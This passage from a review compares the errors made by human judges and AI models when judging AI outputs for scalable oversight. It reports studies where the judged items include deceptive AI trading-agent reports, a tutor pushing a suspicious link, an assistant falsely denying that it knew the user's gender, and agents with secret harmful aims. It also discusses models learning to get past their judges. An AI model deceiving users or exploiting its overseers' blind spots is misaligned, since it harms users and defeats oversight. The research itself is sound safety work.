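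| Low-confidence test items | People alone | People with two AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| 46 that the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| 76 that the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The AI alone was right on 37.7% of these items, so people with its help did about as well as the AI. These percentages correspond to 36 more right answers from people, but 24 of them were on items the AI already had right, where people couldn't improve on it. The improvement on the items the AI got wrong could have been due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

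In the second method, subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine smaller ones. It answered those it was confident about, sent the rest to a person, and combined the answers into a final one. This seemed to help with questions that required looking up several facts in turn, where correct answers rose from 9 to 11 out of 20. But the method got all 17 transcripts about deception wrong.

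The reason was how GPT-5-mini divided the task. In one transcript, a tutor tried to get the user to follow a suspicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten questions about gardening, none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Even if people had answered these questions well, their answers would not have helped with the actual task.

### Safety-related tasks

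For the largest of the three studies, Shi and colleagues chose tasks closer to what a supervisor of AI would do. These included judging whether a model was being deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task, and whether a factual answer was correct. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, and used two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Groups of three people were nearly as accurate (62.5%) as the AI, Sonnet (65.3%), and picking the right judge every time would have added 12.7 percentage points. People were much further behind the AI in the previous study.

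The two models' errors were also more similar to each other than to people's, with an error correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between a model and a human group. Sonnet and Gemini together had an oracle accuracy of 74.9% on the test items, compared with 78.1% and 79.1% when one of the models was paired with a human group. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of tasks, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall. This is good evidence for using people as the second judge, but each human group had three people, and a single person would probably have corrected fewer errors.

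The researchers also looked at where people and Sonnet disagreed.

| Type of item | Only people right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|
| Household robot, unsafe task | 48 | 2 |
| Household robot, safe task | 1 | 15 |
| Honest report by an AI trading agent | 31 | 2 |
| Deceptive report by an AI trading agent | 0 | 4 |
| Which of two nearly identical replies a user preferred | 42 | 25 |
| Which of two more different replies a user preferred | 28 | 75 |
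| Cultural question, Sonnet marked several answers true | 96 | 23 |
| Cultural question, Sonnet marked one answer true | 20 | 133 |

The household-robot figures cover only tasks that named specific objects and actions. The models did far better than people on the small set of questions about bias and fairness.

Several of these differences may come more from how cautious each judge was than from what it could recognise. People refused more household tasks than Sonnet did, whether the tasks were safe or not. Sonnet was more suspicious of the trading reports, so it caught a few more deceptive ones but wrongly flagged many honest ones. A developer might get some of the same gain by telling the model to refuse more household tasks and accuse fewer trading agents. Exactly one answer was true in 93% of the cultural questions, and telling Sonnet this might have prevented many of its errors. The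 potential gain of 12.7 percentage points may therefore overstate what only a person could add.

Xu and colleagues found that, in transcripts where an assistant had a hidden aim, people were better at detecting social manipulation and the AI was better at detecting technical threats. In factual searches, people corrected the AI on questions that needed a single lookup, while the AI was better at linking several facts.

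Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written rules and had a language model use them to decide who should answer each question. On average, this did about one percentage point worse than using the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Patterns that researchers find by reading past disagreements may therefore not apply to new tasks.

### Help that makes people's errors more like the model's

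Shi and colleagues changed both forms of assistance to reduce over-reliance. Sonnet now suggested up to three answers in random order and didn't show its confidence. Gemini split tasks into smaller questions and explained how each related to the original task. The last column of the table gives the accuracy from always picking the right judge. The figures in that column for people with help are calculated from the published ones.

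| Human groups | Right on all items | Right when the model was wrong | Oracle accuracy with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
| Suggestions from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 72% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 71% |

Gemini's help made people two percentage points more accurate, but it lowered the highest accuracy they and Gemini could achieve together by about five points. People did better on the items Gemini got right and worse on the ones where it needed correcting. Measuring only people's accuracy would have made the help look like a success.

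In one transcript, an assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three people who judged the transcript without help correctly called the assistant deceptive. Sonnet suggested both the right answer and the wrong one, but gave a much weaker argument for the right one. Two of the three people who saw its suggestions judged the assistant honest.

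On one set of deception tasks, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked from the list of suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time. When Gemini divided a task into smaller questions, people often had little left to answer themselves. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions.

Some of the drop may not come from copying the models. The researchers can't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The assistants also couldn't search the web, although the models they were compared with could on the factual and cultural questions. Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy on the factual questions by 26 percentage points, and better-informed suggestions might have done less harm.

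### Routing on the safety tasks

Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing. Even with the rule that did best on the test items in each combination, routing averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single judge. Results were slightly better when they pooled all the test items. The best rule for Sonnet and unaided people reached 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and a ceiling of 79.1%.

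The rules failed mainly on the three sets of tasks about deception and unsafe actions, where a second judge would have been most useful. On those sets, a rule based on how often a model repeated its answer and the written rules about content missed the same corrections, about 59% of those that people could have made. On the other five sets, the share that both missed was only 3% or 4%.

A model that makes the same mistake every time scores as highly confident on this measure. On 39 of the unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, while all three people gave the right one. Sonnet and the people therefore tied at the highest possible confidence, and the rule broke the tie in Sonnet's favour.

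Routing again worked best on factual questions, where adding people raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%. But Gemini alone got 89.2% right, so switching from Sonnet to Gemini would have helped more than adding people.

### Assistance that leaves the decision to people

The form of the help also seems to matter. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) asked people to choose the legal provision that a piece of online content might violate. Some people received a recommendation with an explanation, while others used an "evaluative" assistant, which set out evidence for and against the options without recommending one. In the cases where the AI was wrong, people with the evaluative assistant were right 28 percentage points more often. This fits with Jain and colleagues' finding about evidence.

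People can also catch errors when the AI does make a recommendation. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked requests for a court to rule against someone who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. The AI assistant alone did better than people alone on every legal requirement, and people with the assistant did better still on most of them. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but relied on some. Checking a file against specific requirements may be easier than deciding whether a whole conversation is deceptive, because each recommendation covers one point that the reviewer can look up.

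Experts may respond differently. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, in which the researchers had planted some errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they changed their own ratings only 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. They mostly kept their own judgement, which limited both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice.

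### Who the judges were and which tasks they got

All three main studies recruited members of the public online. Experts would probably correct more errors on difficult science questions, and perhaps in long records of an AI agent's work. Xu and colleagues let their unaided participants use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely. Some of the "human" answers may therefore include a chatbot's mistakes, which would make people's errors look more like the model's than they are.

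The choice of tasks made the potential gain look larger. Shi and colleagues considered more than 40 existing tests and kept only those on which a model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a test because models already did too well on it. For example, a model was right 95.8% of the time on a test of finding hidden flaws in computer code. The potential gain of 12.7 points therefore applies only to tasks that models still found difficult.

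Some of the answers marked correct are also questionable. In the transcripts about secret harmful tasks, the label seems to record whether the agent completed the harmful task, so an agent that tried and failed could count as innocent. In the comparisons of two replies, judges didn't see the earlier conversation that the original user had seen. When a person and a model both seem wrong on such items, their judgement may have been reasonable.

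Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are much weaker than the leading models of December 2026. Newer models would probably leave people fewer errors to correct on these items, but supervisors will also have to judge longer and more complicated outputs from them. Nobody has measured how often people and the best current models fail on the same outputs.

The three studies measured errors in existing outputs, and none trained a model against a combined human and AI judge. Similarly, people measured KataGo's strength in ordinary games of Go before anyone looked for its blind spot. Jain and colleagues suggest that a mixed team would be harder to exploit than either judge alone, because a model would have to find mistakes that both overlook. If so, people could be worth including even where they add little accuracy on ordinary outputs. Testing this would require training one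 model against an AI judge and another against the mixed team, then having independent experts look for errors that each model had learned to get past its judge.
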